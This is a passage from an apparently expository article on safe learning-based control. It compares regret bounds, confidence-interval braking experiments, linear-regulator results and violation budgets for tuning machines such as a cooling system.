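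With a permitted risk of one in a million, the final list contained 3.6 components on average. The controller narrowed the list to one component in 10.6% of the 100,000 simulated runs, and shortened it but left more than one component in 88.9%. The average reward per round was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a controller that protected all eight components and 1 for one that was given the identity of the faulty component. The controller never removed the faulty component from the list.

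### Braking as a repeatable experiment

Saligrama also proves a positive result for machines that can repeat a safe and informative experiment. In the main example, a vehicle repeatedly drives towards a wall from distance D. In each episode, the controller chooses the entry speed, brakes as hard as possible and gets a noisy measurement of the deceleration. The vehicle then returns to the start. The reward is the entry speed.

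If full braking slows the vehicle at a rate θ, it can stop within a distance D from any speed up to √(2Dθ). The controller is given only a range for θ, so it starts at the highest speed that is safe for the lowest θ in that range. After each episode, it calculates a confidence interval for θ and uses the lower end to set the next speed. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain θ, and so every episode is safe.

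In the simulation, D = 1, the true θ is 1, θ is known to lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The controller starts at a speed of 1, and the best safe speed is 1.41. If the average of the readings equals the true value, the controller enters at about 1.27 after 100 episodes and 1.39 after 5,000. A controller that stayed at 1 would lose 0.41 per episode, or about 2,070 over 5,000 episodes. By a rough calculation, the learning controller loses about 190.

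Saligrama proves that the total loss grows no faster than √(T log T), so the average loss per episode approaches zero. Hard braking keeps providing information because the vehicle stops safely, returns to the same state and still has the same brakes. A full command on the heat-limited device is also informative, but it uses up margin that the next test would need. Braking would have the same problem if every hard stop permanently wore the brakes. The proof therefore assumes that the experiments do not change θ.

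The proof also assumes that only one number is unknown and that its low values are always the cautious ones. The number must lie within a known range, and the system must be able to return to the same starting state before each test. The cruise control that tests its brakes on the road fails the last condition because its speed and gap differ from one test to the next.

Repeated measurements are not enough if the controller does not account for their error. If it chose its speed from the average reading instead of the lower end of the interval, each episode after the first would have a 50% chance of a collision with the wall, because the average is too high half the time. More data would make collisions gentler but no less likely in any given episode. The chance of at least one collision would reach 82% by the eleventh episode and 94% by the 101st.

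### When random disturbances do the testing

Some systems continue to provide information without a reset. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) studies linear regulation with random disturbances in every direction. The controller starts with a known policy that satisfies the constraints with a margin. It calculates a more aggressive policy from optimistic estimates, then moves that policy back towards the known one until it can verify that the result is safe.

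The loss over T steps grows roughly as √T, an improvement on the earlier rate of T^(2/3) for systems with several state variables. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million steps is 1,000 instead of 10,000. The safety requirement is weaker than Saligrama's because it limits the probability of a violation at each step rather than over the whole run.

Constraints can even speed up learning. In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2025) consider a system with one state variable and one command. If the controller always sets the command to a fixed multiple of the state, the drift and the input effect are hard to separate in the data, as in the recorded run from an existing controller in the second section. Departing from this rule near a safety limit makes the data more varied. They prove that learning is faster whenever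 the limits affect the best controller, and that the total loss grows at most roughly as √T.

These results do not contradict the lower bound, because the disturbances keep moving the state and so give the controller new information without using up a fixed margin. In the heat-limited device, nothing varies unless the controller uses up some of the margin.

### Allowing a budget of violations

Saligrama's lower bound also does not apply if the designers cap the total amount of violation instead of the probability of any violation. The controller can then try commands close to the unknown limit, even though some will exceed it.

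*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) studies this relaxation for repeated choices with unknown linear rewards and constraints. Its method starts without any action known to be safe. In each round, it chooses the action with the highest plausible reward among those that would be safe under at least one plausible set of constraints. Over T rounds, the lost reward grows only as log² T. The total violation, which safe choices in other rounds do not reduce, grows roughly as √T, so the average violation per round approaches zero.

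Gangrade and colleagues also show that no method can always keep both totals below order √T. Suppose the reward is x, the constraint is ax ≤ 0.25, and a is either 0.495 or 0.505. The largest safe x is then about 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. If each reading of ax has noise with standard deviation 1, even 10,000 readings near x = 0.5 provide only about 0.125 nats of information about which value of a is correct, so the controller cannot reliably tell which limit applies. Choosing x above 0.5 breaks the constraint if a = 0.505, while choosing x below 0.5 loses reward if a = 0.495.

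A controller that must avoid violations from the first round needs to know at least one safe action in advance. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) gives methods for controllers with and without this knowledge. If a safe action is known, the controller has no violations, with high probability, and its total lost reward over T rounds grows at a rate of about √T. The loss is larger if the known action is only just safe. If no safe action is known, the lost reward and the total violation both grow at about that rate. These methods add random noise to the estimates and then solve a much simpler optimisation problem than the 2024 method does.

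Violation budgets suit machines that can tolerate small, brief violations of a limit. *VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) used one to tune a simulated cooling system with a limit on the temperature of the refrigerant leaving the compressor. High temperatures break down the oil and increase wear, but a brief, small excess does little harm. Each violation used up an amount of the budget equal to the square of the excess in kelvins, so a budget of 10 allowed one excess of 3 K or ten of 1 K.

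The algorithm adjusted a valve and two fan speeds, starting from settings known to be safe. Before each trial, it checked that the violation cost was unlikely to exceed the remaining budget. After 20 trials, it cut power use by about 9% compared with the best of the starting settings. A tuning method without a budget incurred a violation cost more than ten times as high. A budget of 20 brought little further benefit.

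Unlike in the bandit problem, a violation makes later rounds more dangerous for the heat-limited device, because its margin carries over. To clear a healthy device 99% of the time at a risk of one in a million, the controller would need test commands whose squares add up to about 50. A worn device would end those tests 46 units beyond its limit. If it fails as soon as the margin runs out, a violation budget is useless, and the designers would do better to add cooling or a sensor that measures the remaining margin.
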